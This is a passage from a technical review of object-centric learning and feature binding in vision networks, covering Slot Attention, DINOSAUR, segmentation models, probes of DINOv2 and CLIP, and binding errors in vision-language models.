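In a small example, three patches have the single-number features 3, 2.5 and −3, and two slots start at 0.5 and −0.5. The linear maps leave everything unchanged, and the weighted mean replaces the old slot, with no recurrent unit. For the first patch, the scores are 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and −0.5 × 3 = −1.5, so the first slot's share is e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^−1.5) = 0.953.

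| Patch | Share of the slot at 0.5 | Share of the slot at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.076 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.953 |
| **Total** | 1.924 | 1.076 |

The weighted sums of the patches are 5.026 for the first slot and −2.526 for the second. Dividing each sum by the slot's total weight moves the slots to about 2.61 and −2.35. A second round moves them to 2.75 and −3.00, which are the averages of the two groups of patches.

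In ordinary attention, the softmax runs over the patches instead, so each slot's attention weights don't depend on the other slots. If both slots start on the positive side, say at 0.5 and 1, ordinary attention moves them to 2.62 and 2.80, and neither describes the patch at −3. With the softmax over slots, the slot at 1 gets most of the weight on the two positive patches and moves to 2.17, while the slot at 0.5 gets most of the weight on the negative patch and moves to −1.10.

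Training needs no labels. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask that shows where the picture applies, then blends the pictures using the masks. Training minimizes the squared difference between the blend and the original image, an error with no explicit term for objects. Each slot is a short vector, which can describe one coherent region more accurately than scraps of several, so training can reduce the error by putting one object in each slot.

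### From rendered shapes to photographs

Two networks from 2019, MONet and IODINE, had already represented each scene as a set of vectors in a common format and learned by reconstruction. Both had to encode and decode several times per image. IODINE decodes its current estimate, compares the result with the image and uses the difference to improve the estimate. Slot Attention encodes once and repeats only the attention steps, which take little computation. On CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with up to six simple solids, Slot Attention took about 24 hours to train on eight processors, while IODINE took about seven days.

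Both methods grouped the pixels of those scenes almost perfectly. The usual score is the adjusted Rand index, which compares two groupings and is 0% for chance agreement and 100% for a perfect match. Researchers usually compute it on foreground pixels only and call it FG-ARI. Slot Attention and IODINE both scored 98.8% on CLEVR6, while a network that produced its slots in a fixed order scored 60.4%. Slot Attention also scored 98.5% on a greyscale version, so it did not depend on colour differences. It still performed well on scenes with up to ten objects, more than in its training scenes, once Locatello and colleagues gave it more slots. But they expected it to struggle with complicated textures and backgrounds, as IODINE did.

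*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (Seitzer, Horn and colleagues, 2022) found that Slot Attention did only about as well as cutting the image into regular blocks when tested on rendered scenes of realistic, scanned objects. A larger network did not solve the problem. Their explanation is that a network can reduce pixel error quickly by getting colours roughly right, which finds objects only where each has a distinct colour.

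Their own network, DINOSAUR, keeps Slot Attention but reconstructs something else. It passes the image through DINO, a vision transformer that has learned from images without labels, and trains the slots to reproduce DINO's patch features h:

loss = ‖y − h‖²

Here y is the decoder's output. A dog's patches may differ a lot in colour, but their DINO features are fairly uniform, so one slot can reproduce them all. DINOSAUR was the first unsupervised object-centric network to work on everyday photographs from the COCO and Pascal VOC collections. Features from three other self-supervised methods also worked reasonably well.

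DINO's features evidently already contained some of the information needed to separate objects. Seitzer and colleagues applied *k-means*, a standard clustering method, directly to these features, with no slots and no training beyond DINO's own. On the rendered scenes where Slot Attention failed, this did better than Slot Attention, though not as well as DINOSAUR.

Later networks have changed the decoder again. Akan (2025), in *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios*, connects slots to a pretrained image generator and adds a vector for background and style. When applied to video, the method can remove, replace or insert an object through its slot. In the example of the red circle and the blue square, summing the features made this kind of edit impossible.

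### How much of slot attention is clustering?

The worked example left out the learned maps and the recurrent unit for simplicity. Joy, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics*, studied the same stripped-down rule on photographs to find out how much the learned parts contribute. Their *simplified slot attention* has nothing to train in the grouping step:

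sᵢ ← Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ / Σⱼ aᵢⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(β sᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₘ exp(β sₘ·xⱼ)

The constant β sets how sharply the slots divide the patches. This is close to *soft k-means*, which moves each cluster centre to the weighted mean of the points near it. Soft k-means computes its shares from distances, exp(−β‖sᵢ − xⱼ‖²), where slot attention uses inner products. The squared distance expands to

‖sᵢ − xⱼ‖² = ‖sᵢ‖² − 2sᵢ·xⱼ + ‖xⱼ‖²

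The last term is the same for every slot, so it cancels in the softmax. If the slots have equal lengths, the first term cancels too, and the two methods give identical shares when slot attention's β is twice that of soft k-means. The slots at 0.5 and −0.5 have equal lengths, so the first update in the example was also a step of soft k-means. After that the lengths differ, so the two methods give different shares.

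Joy and colleagues compared grouping methods on Pascal VOC, using six slots and frozen DINO features from 196 patches. They measured *mean best overlap* (mBO). To compute it, they matched each true object with the predicted mask that overlapped it most, divided the area the two shared by the area they covered together, and averaged the results across objects.

| Grouping method | mBO, single objects | mBO, object classes | FG-ARI |
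|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 38.3 | 40.8 | 0.186 |
| Simplified slot attention | 37.4 | 40.9 | 0.155 |
| Soft k-means | 33.5 | 38.6 | 0.222 |
| k-means | 30.5 | 35.6 | 0.259 |
| Simplified, with a sum instead of a mean | 19.2 | 23.0 | 0.499 |

Removing every learned part from the grouping step lowers overlap by less than a point. Overlap drops more, by about 3 points, when the masks come from the decoder, and reconstruction is slightly worse, so the learned parts do improve what the slots contain. These results come from one dataset and one set of features. In that setting, a slot is largely a cluster of similar patch features, so which patches are grouped as an object depends on which ones have similar DINO features.

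This matters when a scene contains two things of the same kind. Binding requires separate slots for two neighbouring sheep, but clustering by similarity can put both in one slot unless the features also record which sheep each patch belongs to. Every method in the table overlaps better with class masks, which cover all the sheep at once, than with masks of single objects. This may be because slots sometimes merge similar neighbours, though larger masks may also be easier to match.

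The last row of the table shows that a high FG-ARI can be misleading. Replacing the mean with a sum lets some slots shrink to nothing, until only a few remain active. This collapsed version has by far the best FG-ARI, because the score ignores the background and does not penalise a slot for spilling into it.

### Split objects, merged objects and the meaning of "one"

The designer normally fixes the number of slots in advance, although the number of objects varies from scene to scene. If there are too few slots, one slot has to cover several objects, and if there are too many, several slots may split one object between them. Slot Attention can leave spare slots empty on simple scenes but often doesn't on photographs. *MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows a train that a slot network has divided into unrelated parts.

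MetaSlot fills the slots once, matches each to the nearest entry in a learned list of 512 typical objects, and deletes any slot that matches the same entry as an earlier one. The remaining slots then go through a second round of attention. The deletion rule could remove a real object, since two sheep could match the same entry just as two halves of one sheep could. An earlier method, AdaSlot, predicts the number of slots from the image, but according to Liu and colleagues it does not score better than ordinary Slot Attention on photographs.

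*When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) compares slots by where they attend instead of what they contain. If two slots attend to largely the same patches, the method replaces both with an average, weighted by how much of the image each one covers. This rule should be less likely to merge neighbouring sheep, because their patches do not overlap. Adding the method to DINOSAUR during training raised mBO for single objects from 44.0 to 47.8 on Pascal VOC, and from 42.4 to 48.4 on MOVi-C, a set of rendered scenes with 3–10 scanned objects. Using it only after training brought gains of about 2 points on each. Chatzisavvas and colleagues also leave FG-ARI out of their main results because it rewards excessive merging. On MOVi-E, which has 11–23 objects per scene, their method raised FG-ARI from 32 to 64, a figure they consider misleading.

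All these corrections assume a right number of objects, but a man in a hat could count as one object, as two, or as a face, a coat, a pair of hands and a hat. Seitzer and colleagues describe the grouping as somewhat arbitrary, since it depends on scale and level of detail. Early slot networks in effect treated an object as any pattern that recurs across the training images, while DINOSAUR treats it as a region with uniform features. In both cases, the number of slots determines how finely the scene is divided. In benchmarks, whoever drew the masks decided what counts as an object, so a network can lose points for a division that would suit another task.

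### Have segmentation models already met the goal?

*Segmentation models* are trained on example masks to outline the things in an image. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that these models have largely achieved what slot networks were designed to do. The researchers tested two segmentation models, SAM and HQES, on MOVi scenes without further training and compared them with DINOSAUR and FT-DINOSAUR, a newer version that also fine-tunes its encoder.

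| Method | FG-ARI, MOVi-C | mBO, MOVi-C | FG-ARI, MOVi-E | mBO, MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

On the crowded MOVi-E scenes, the segmentation models achieve more than twice the overlap of the best slot network. The comparison is unequal because the slot networks never saw a mask in training. Rubinstein and colleagues reply that restricting training to unlabelled images no longer makes sense now that good masks are easy to get. They add that infants, whom the field often cites as its model, learn from motion and depth as well as still images.

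To represent an outlined object, Rubinstein and colleagues cut it out along its mask, put it on a grey background, enlarge it and pass it through an ordinary image encoder. This separates objects more strictly than slots do. DINO's patches exchange information before Slot Attention groups them, so a slot for a cow may contain traces of the meadow, whereas an encoder given only the cut-out cow receives none of the meadow's pixels.

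Their test, OCCAM, measures whether this isolation reduces image classifiers' known reliance on backgrounds. In Waterbirds, for example, most water birds appear over water, and classifiers do worse on those shown over land. OCCAM makes a cut-out for every mask, picks one as the foreground object and classifies it with the caption-trained network CLIP. The foreground is picked by one of two rules. The clear-cut rule takes the cut-out for which five classifiers give the most clear-cut predictions. The correct-label rule takes the cut-out for which the *correct* label gets the highest probability. In each pair of figures in the table, the first comes from the clear-cut rule and the second from the correct-label rule.

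| Test (accuracy, %) | Whole image | FT-DINOSAUR masks | HQES masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6 | 83.8 / 92.1 | 86.8 / 96.0 |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2 | 95.2 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 100.0 |
| ImageNet-9, mixed backgrounds | 91.9 | 84.0 / 93.8 | 88.6 / 95.2 |
| ImageNet-D, unusual backgrounds | 17.6 | 52.4 / 57.7 | 60.4 / 68.0 |

The near-perfect scores all come from the correct-label rule, which no deployed system could use. The rule also inflates the scores, because an image counts as a success if the cut-out that looks most like the right answer is classified correctly. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge this. They use the rule to separate the quality of the cut-outs from the difficulty of choosing among them, and they name that choice as the main unsolved problem. With the rule that a real system could use, masks still improve accuracy a lot on ImageNet-D and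 somewhat on Waterbirds, but they reduce it on ImageNet-9. HQES masks are at least as good as FT-DINOSAUR's in every row.

Researchers can also use cut-outs to check what a dataset tests. CounterAnimals contains photos of animals on typical and unusual backgrounds, and CLIP is 15.0 points less accurate on the unusual ones. The dataset's designers attributed this gap to the backgrounds. When the animals are cut out with HQES and placed on grey, the gap is still 8.5 points, so over half of the original gap seems to come from the animals being harder to recognise in those photos.

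The evidence is therefore strong that segmentation models can find objects, and fairly good that they can be used to recognise an object apart from its surroundings. OCCAM does not test counting objects, relating them to each other or predicting what they will do next, which are reasons to represent a scene as a set of objects.

### What can a larger system do with slots?

In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) agree that outlining objects is a poor test. They instead measure how well a language model can answer questions about an image from its slots. They trained a small connecting network to convert seven slot vectors into inputs for a language model, then trained both on about 665,000 examples of instructions and questions about images. As a reference, they replaced the slots with 196 patch vectors from DINOv2. A "blind" version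 received random noise. The scores below are for Qwen2-7B, the larger of their two language models. mFRESA is their own network, which reconstructs pixels and two kinds of features at once.

| Test (accuracy, %) | Blind | FT-DINOSAUR | mFRESA | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (VQAv2) | 45.8 | 66.1 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| Is this object present? (POPE) | 65.1 | 81.9 | 82.7 | 83.3 |
| Unusual textures and settings (OOD-CV) | 51.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 | 58.4 |
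| Choosing the right caption (SugarCrepe) | 53.3 | 81.2 | 83.2 | 88.1 |
| Natural adversarial pairs (NaturalBench) | 0.5 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 9.9 |

Seven vectors are enough to answer many questions about an image, especially whether an object is present. But slots do worse than DINOv2's undivided patches on SugarCrepe, where the wrong caption may swap the attributes of two objects. This is disappointing because such swaps test binding, where slots should have an advantage. The comparison doesn't show that grouping itself caused the worse result, because slots also compress the image into far fewer vectors. Slot networks beat DINOv2 on some questions, such as how many dogs there would be if two left, but only with the smaller language model.

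Singh and colleagues also conclude that scores for finding objects hardly predict usefulness, but their rank correlation of −0.2 between mask overlap and VQAv2 accuracy is weak evidence because it covers only four networks. The correlation is negative because of FT-DINOSAUR, which has the best masks and the lowest accuracy. The other three networks rank in the same order on both measures. With the larger language model, FT-DINOSAUR is within 0.2 points of an older DINOSAUR built on DINOv2 features on VQAv2, and 3 points ahead of it on SugarCrepe. Over eight networks and a different set of questions, the correlation was weakly positive, at 0.35 and 0.50 for the two language models.

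Another of their measures is more relevant to interpretability. For each correct answer, they used gradients to find the slots that influenced it most, then measured how much those slots overlapped with the objects the question was about. mFRESA answered 71.4% of the questions correctly, but its score fell to 15.9% when each correct answer was weighted by that overlap. Gradients are a rough guide to influence, and imperfect masks also lower the score. Even so, someone who explained an answer by pointing to the most influential slots would often point to the wrong part of the picture.

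The evidence from planning is more favourable. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) trained *world models*, networks that predict how a scene will change after an action, and used them to choose actions in simulated tasks. They took slots from successive stages in the training of one slot network, SlotContrast, and kept the rest of the method fixed. On a task where an agent has to push a T-shaped block to a target, planning success rose almost in step with slot quality (correlation of 0.96 for FG-ARI and 0.94 for mBO) and levelled off once the slots were good. On a second task, with cubes in three dimensions, it levelled off early. Other properties of an encoder also tend to improve during training, so the correlation may not be due to better separation alone.

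Nazirjonov and colleagues also explain why an earlier world model planned well with poor slots. The model received the agent's own position as an extra input and was trained to predict some slots from the others. It succeeded in 85.3% of attempts with both aids and 74.7% without them. With SlotContrast's cleaner slots, the success rate was 84.7% without either aid.

When the researchers changed the objects' appearance, the slot-based planner kept the highest success rates. The success rate fell only moderately for a planner that used DINOv2 patch features without slots, but it collapsed for one whose encoder had learned from the task's own data. Nazirjonov and colleagues therefore attribute most of the robustness to the pretrained features and a smaller share to slots. When they changed the objects' shapes, which alters how the objects move when pushed, every planner failed, with or without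 slots. Neither they nor Singh and colleagues tried cut-outs from a segmentation model as inputs, so nobody has yet compared slots with cut-outs on reasoning or planning.

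## Do ordinary vision networks learn to represent objects on their own?

DINOSAUR works because DINO's patch features already separate many objects, even though DINO has no slots. Li and colleagues measured how well ordinary vision transformers separate objects. They reasoned that, since only attention moves information between patches, any grouping into objects must appear as a relation between pairs of patches, which they named *IsSameObject*.

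### Do two patches belong to one object?

The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled object outlines. The researchers divided each photograph into 1,369 patches. In every round of training, they drew 64 of these patches at random and trained probes on the pairs among them. Below, x and y are the vectors of two patches, and σ turns a score into a probability.

- The linear probe, σ(Wx + Wy + b), adds up weighted features of both patches.
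- The diagonal quadratic probe, σ(xᵀWy + b) with a diagonal W, multiplies each feature of one patch by the same feature of the other.
- The full quadratic probe, σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b), projects both vectors into a smaller space and can multiply any feature by any other.
- The pointwise probes classify each patch separately, by category or by individual object, and then compare the answers. If p(c) and q(c) are the probabilities of class c for the two patches, the score is Σ p(c)q(c).

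A linear probe is badly suited to the task, for the same reason that it could not pick out the "matched" objects in the two-unit example. If one number in each patch vector is 1 on the first of two cars and −1 on the second, two patches from the same car sum to 2 or −2, while two from different cars sum to 0. No single threshold on the sum separates the two kinds of pair, but the product does, because it is always 1 for the same car and −1 for different cars.

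The full quadratic probe did best from the middle layers onwards. Its lead over the diagonal version suggests the information is spread across many features. Its lead over the category probe suggests the vectors contain information beyond category, such as which of two cars a patch belongs to. The table gives the full quadratic probe's accuracy at each network's best layer. Always answering "different" would score 72.6%, and the third column gives the share of the gap between that baseline and 100% that the probe closes.

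| Network | Accuracy | Share of the gap | Best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 51% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 54% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Trained on category labels | 84.2% | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 38% | 0.65 |
| MAE | 76.3% | 14% | 0.13 |

A single threshold on the distance between two patch vectors achieves 77.2%, a stricter baseline, and MAE falls below it. Since these networks have much the same architecture, Li and colleagues conclude that binding depends on the training objective. DINO learns to give matching outputs for different views of one image, which rewards features that stay consistent for an object across views. MAE learns to fill in hidden patches, and nearby colour and texture may often be enough for that.

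Exact duplicates are the hardest case. The researchers made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In early layers, the probe's scores grouped patches by surface appearance. In the middle layers, they separated the individual cars, and towards the top they grouped all the red cars as one object. The researchers attribute this merging to fading position information. They prove that two identical patches with the same position code would have identical vectors after an attention layer, so only position can distinguish duplicates. Probes for a patch's coordinates become clearly less accurate at layer 21, near the top of the network.

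### Is the signal used?

To isolate the signal, Li and colleagues split each patch vector into the descriptive and binding parts mentioned earlier, h = f + b. For matching patches on identical cars A and B, the descriptions nearly cancel:

h_A − h_B ≈ b_A − b_B

In an image of four identical cars, they subtracted one car's patch vectors from those of each of the other three. The differences formed three clusters that were already separable in the three directions of greatest variation, so the signal occupies a small subspace. But the cars also stand in different places, and the method assigns any difference in position to b. In this image, a code for which car a patch belongs to would look the same as a code for where the patch is.

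The probe's scores are only weakly linked to attention. In the middle layers, they correlate with the next layer's attention weights at 0.16 and 0.20, or 3–4% of the variance. These correlations come from a simple picture of two cars and a boat.

Better evidence comes from the deletion experiment mentioned earlier. The researchers removed the signal at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large by shuffling the binding vectors among an image's patches. They then trained new linear readouts to outline categories and individual objects, and measured overlap, the average agreement between predicted and true regions.

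| | Unchanged | Half shuffled | All shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, categories | 44.1% | 41.0% | 39.2% |
| Overlap, individual objects | 35.1% | 31.4% | 28.2% |
| DINO's training loss | 0.618 | 0.659 | 0.675 |

They also tried the reverse, giving every patch the average binding vector of its true object. Overlap for individual objects rose to 37.0%, while overlap for categories fell to 43.6%. Both results are consistent with a binding signal that later computation can use. However, shuffling also scrambles position information, and scrambling another component of the same size might do similar damage. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and downstream task performance.

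### Telling two zebras apart

Patches from the same object tend to be close together and to belong to the same category, and a probe can use both cues. *Objects as Addresses* (Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2026) removes the category cue by comparing only patches on objects of the same category in the same image, such as two zebras. It removes the proximity cue by including equally many same-object and different-object pairs for every distance and direction between patches. Ranking pairs by proximity alone scores 0.79 without this matching and 0.5, which is chance, with it. The score is the probability that a random same-object pair ranks above a random different-object pair.

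They trained no probe. Instead, they compared vectors that the networks compute anyway. Each layer of a transformer has several attention *heads*, and each head computes its own queries, keys and values, much as Slot Attention does. Across eight networks, similarity between whole patch vectors scored only 0.55–0.63. The best comparison based on queries, keys or attention weights scored 0.62–0.81, while values were better at distinguishing categories. Which individual a patch belongs to therefore has more effect on where the patch draws information from than on the information it supplies. (Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, found object information in queries, keys and values alike, but their aim was to locate objects, which does not require telling two zebras apart.)

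MAE's best head scored 0.81 on one of the test sets, the highest of all eight networks. This conflicts with the other study's conclusion that MAE largely lacks binding. The two studies used different network sizes and photographs, so their numbers are not comparable. The quadratic probe took whole patch vectors as input, so its failure on MAE may only mean that the signal is hard to extract from those vectors.

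For each patch, Sabri and colleagues also computed an *attention address*, the average position of the patches it attends to. In one DINOv2 head, a person's head and torso usually share an address although they look different. Addresses distinguished people with a score of 0.935, against 0.651 for patch vectors. When they pasted identical zebras into a photograph, each zebra had its own address, and moving one moved only its own address. This head is in layer 10 of 12, so some late heads still separate duplicates that the quadratic probe merges near the top of the network.

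They then edited the five numbers that describe the part of a patch's query that steers attention towards a region of the image. In 215 photographs of several people, they replaced the numbers for a patch on person A with those from a patch on person B. The head's attention moved from A towards B, whereas random changes of the same size left it largely in place. Later heads that separate individuals still favoured A. The five numbers therefore control where this head attends, but changing them does not change which person the rest of the network associates with the patch.

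Clustering patches by these five numbers grouped repeated objects much better than clustering DINOv2's final features, with an FG-ARI of 0.615 against 0.289. So when a slot network merges two sheep, the underlying vision network may still contain the information that would separate them, even if it is hard to find in the features that the slot network groups. But the clusters are not complete objects, and the method leaves the background in fragments, which FG-ARI does not penalise.

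### From grouped patches to bound features

Even a network that groups patches correctly might fail to record which features belong together, for example if it condenses the whole image to "red, blue, circle, square". Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define a measure for this second ability. A *feature code* F lists which features a scene contains, and an *object code* O lists which combinations it contains. The binding information in a representation Z is the amount by which Z reduces uncertainty about O:

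I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify something. Suppose every picture shows either a red circle with a blue square or a blue circle with a red square, equally often. Specifying the objects takes one bit. Both kinds of picture contain the same four features, so the summed code is always (1, 1, 1, 1) and carries none of that bit. The tensor product code carries all of it.

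In richer scenes, knowing the features narrows down the objects, so a representation can score well without binding anything. The second measure removes this contribution. Because the objects determine the features, it reduces to a subtraction:

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

To estimate these quantities, the researchers train probes to predict whether each possible object is present, given the representation and the answers for the objects before it. A probe's average error in bits cannot be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so a weak probe underestimates I(O; Z). The second measure can be too high, because a weak probe for features makes the subtracted term too small.

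Their main test used pictures of 18 coloured shapes drawn from 64 combinations. DINOv2-Large turns each picture into patch vectors and one *summary vector*, which many applications use to represent the whole image. The table shows the share of the available information that probes recovered.

| Vectors | Probe | Binding information | Beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
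| Summary | Quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary | Deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patches | Attention, then quadratic | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The summary vector retains less than half of the binding information, and a linear probe recovers almost none of it beyond what the features imply. In another version of the quadratic probe, all red objects share one set of weights and all squares share another, so it detects a red square by multiplying a colour projection by a shape projection. This version lost only 2.4 of 39.9 bits. Smolensky's tensor products also bind by multiplying features, though the network learned its code without any such rule.

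The high score for patches is less impressive than it looks, because a patch on a red circle shows both the colour and part of the outline. Its vector can therefore record the combination without information from elsewhere in the image. The probe then mainly has to find the right patch, and its largest attention weight almost always fell on the object in question.

Averaging patches can destroy this information. If an edit changes M of N patches, the average moves by only M/N of their mean change, and every irrelevant object also affects the average. Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) tested this on SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP, in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*. Classifiers had to name the colour and shape of one small target among 10–50 other objects, before and after the target was edited. Those that read a single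 vector for the whole image got both answers right at most 3.5% of the time, where chance is 2.8%. A classifier that first learned which patches to weight got both right 93.5% of the time.

The advantage was smaller in photographs. The selective classifier correctly identified the colours of two things of the same kind, such as two animals, in 17% of cases, compared with about 4% for whole-image vectors. Even a classifier given the true location got both colours right in only 33% of cases. These results, like those of Huang and colleagues, come entirely from decoding. Huang and colleagues warn that the network's own later stages may not have access to the information their probes recover.

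### CLIP and the swapped caption

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each produces a single vector. Training makes the vectors of an image and its caption similar, and users rely on that similarity to match new images to descriptions. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tested CLIP on pictures of two coloured objects. Each picture came with two captions, one correct and one with the colours swapped. CLIP chose the correct caption 50–56% of the time on three datasets, little better than chance.

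They then trained linear probes on each vector separately, for instance to predict the colour of the cube. On colour-object pairs absent from the probes' training data, accuracy was 95–99% for image vectors and 99–100% for text vectors. Guessing among eight colours would give about 12%, but a vector that encoded only which two colours were present would allow a correct guess half the time. For a realistic baseline, they trained encoders to record which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Probes reached 66% on those encoders' image vectors and 85% on their text vectors. CLIP's scores are well above this, so both of its vectors contain binding information.

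The two encoders evidently record the pairs in ways that CLIP's similarity score cannot compare. Koishigarina and colleagues kept both encoders fixed and trained one linear transformation of the text vectors, using swapped captions as wrong answers. This improved matching on three collections of real photographs. The transformation is itself a trained decoder. The improvement shows that a simple matching rule could use the information, although CLIP's original rule barely does.

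### Why the two encoders disagree

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, looked for the form in which CLIP stores the pairs. They found that the vector of a two-object scene is close to a sum of two object vectors:

f(scene) ≈ u₁ + u₂

Averaging over many scenes that contain a red cube gives an estimate of the vector for that object. For one set of rendered scenes, sums of these object vectors explained up to 84% of the variance in image vectors and 92% in text vectors. Sums of separate vectors for "red", "cube" and so on, which don't record which concepts belong to the same object, explained up to 71% and 84%. Most of the variance therefore reflects which concepts are present, and the binding information lies in the remainder.

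Edits to the image vectors support this description. To turn a red cube into a blue one, the researchers subtracted the red cube's vector from the scene's vector and added the blue cube's. On the CLEVR scenes, probes classified the edited vectors as intended 98% of the time. Subtracting the concept vectors reduced probe accuracy for concepts from 94% to 5% but left accuracy for objects at 85%. Subtracting the object vectors reduced both to 2% or less. The researchers measured the effects with probes and retrieval tests, so the edits show how the image vector is organised but do not show that CLIP relies on the object vectors when it matches images to captions.

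Uselis and colleagues also tested whether each object's vector depends on its colour and shape in a simple way. They call the mapping from a list of objects to a scene vector the *binding function*. If it followed a simple rule, a small network should learn the rule from some combinations of colour and shape and predict the vectors of others. They trained networks with one hidden layer of up to 4,096 units to do this, then tested them on scenes containing only new combinations. Once training covered more than 30% of the objects, the predicted vectors conveyed the right concepts over 80% of the time. For image vectors, they conveyed the right objects less than 20% of the time, however large the network.

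They infer that CLIP learns something close to a separate code for each combination. If both encoders do this, no shared rule keeps them aligned on combinations missing from training, which could explain the failures with swapped captions. The inference depends on which networks count as simple, although two other kinds of predictor gave similar results. The success of a single linear transformation also suggests that the encoders' codes have more in common than this account implies.

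A model that uses one vector per scene can avoid this failure. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of transformers from scratch on artificial scenes of up to two objects, holding back some of the possible objects. At first, the transformers recognised concepts in new objects but could not tell which concepts belonged together. Once training covered enough of the possible objects, they could do both almost perfectly. With 400 possible objects, this took about half of them. With 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as coverage rose from 30% to 40%.

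In these transformers, even small networks could learn the binding function. A formula that only adds concept vectors predicted the concepts but not the objects. The best formula adds one product. For two objects, each with a colour and a shape, it is

Σᵢ (u(colourᵢ) + u(shapeᵢ)) + Πᵢ vᵢ(colourᵢ) · vᵢ(shapeᵢ)

where i is 1 or 2 and the products multiply vectors element by element. The sum lists the concepts, and the product gives a different vector for each way of combining them. Across about 500 trained models, those that generalised better also fitted this formula better. That is a correlation, since nobody removed the product term from a model to see whether generalisation failed. When the researchers fitted the same formula to CLIP, it recovered concepts but almost no objects.

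### Errors in vision-language models

A *vision-language model* passes image vectors into a language model that answers questions about the picture. The language model usually receives the patch vectors, with or without a summary vector, so it should have access to the binding information that CLIP's single vector obscures. Yet *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) lists counting, relations between objects and visual analogies among the tasks on which such models still struggle, even where people are almost perfect.

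Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, attribute some of these errors to overlapping vectors. They studied three open models of 7–12 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest current systems. For each colour and each colour-shape pair, they found one direction by training a probe and another by averaging the image vectors of single objects. They then removed the component along one concept's direction, v_A, and added an equal amount along another's, v_B:

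h′ = h − (h·v_A)v_A + (h·v_A)v_B

For colours, success meant that the model reported the new colour in a photograph. For pairs, it had to report the new object and stop reporting the old one, without changing what it reported about a third object.

| Success rate | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, probe direction | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Colour, average direction | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
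| Pair, probe direction | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Pair, average direction | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

The averaged directions clearly affect the models' outputs, but the probe directions mostly don't, even though the probes learned to detect the same concepts. Decoding and intervention therefore give different results here.

The evidence for the explanation of errors is weaker. The researchers showed the models 2–40 coloured shapes and asked whether, for example, a purple heart was among them. The models sometimes missed targets that were present and reported targets that were absent. Accuracy fell as the target's vector became more similar to that of the closest other shape, with correlations of −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. But two shapes have similar vectors largely because they share a colour or an outline, which would make the search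 harder under almost any explanation. A crowded picture is also more likely to contain a close match, so crowding may explain part of the effect. The researchers did not test whether moving the vectors apart made errors rarer.

Interventions have given a clearer picture of how the models find the right object. Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, report that vision-language models use position as an index. Some attention heads compute the position of the object in question, and others use it to retrieve the object's features. (Language models use comparable indices for text, which a later section covers.)

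Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, traced such an index with activation patching. They showed Qwen2-VL a picture of three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of one, identified by its place next to another. They then replaced the vector at the last word of the question with one from a run on a picture of different squares, where the answer was, for example, the third square. Replacing the vector in layers 0–19 did not change the model's answer. In layers 20–22, the model gave the colour of the third square in the *original* picture, so the transplanted vector contained a position and no colour. From layer 23, the model gave the colour from the other picture, so the colour had already been retrieved by that layer.

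Most of the information about position comes from the vision encoder. Linear probes could read an object's place in the row from its patches almost perfectly, and they also worked on nearby background patches. Cui and colleagues corrected up to 55% of the models' wrong answers about spatial relations in everyday photographs by amplifying this signal across all the image vectors. In those cases, the information was present but too weak to determine the answer.

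People make similar binding errors when they see a scene only briefly, and they avoid them by attending to one object at a time. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* applies the same approach to vision-language models. The model writes out the coordinates of each object in turn before it gives a count, so it can answer using an explicit list of objects as well as the image vectors.

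## Can a network learn to keep the separate properties of things apart?

A disentangled representation has a separate part for each independent property, such as a shape's colour, size or position. Researchers call these properties *factors of variation*. They disagree about what counts as a part, but most mean a single coordinate, so that changing the shape's colour changes one number and leaves the others unchanged.

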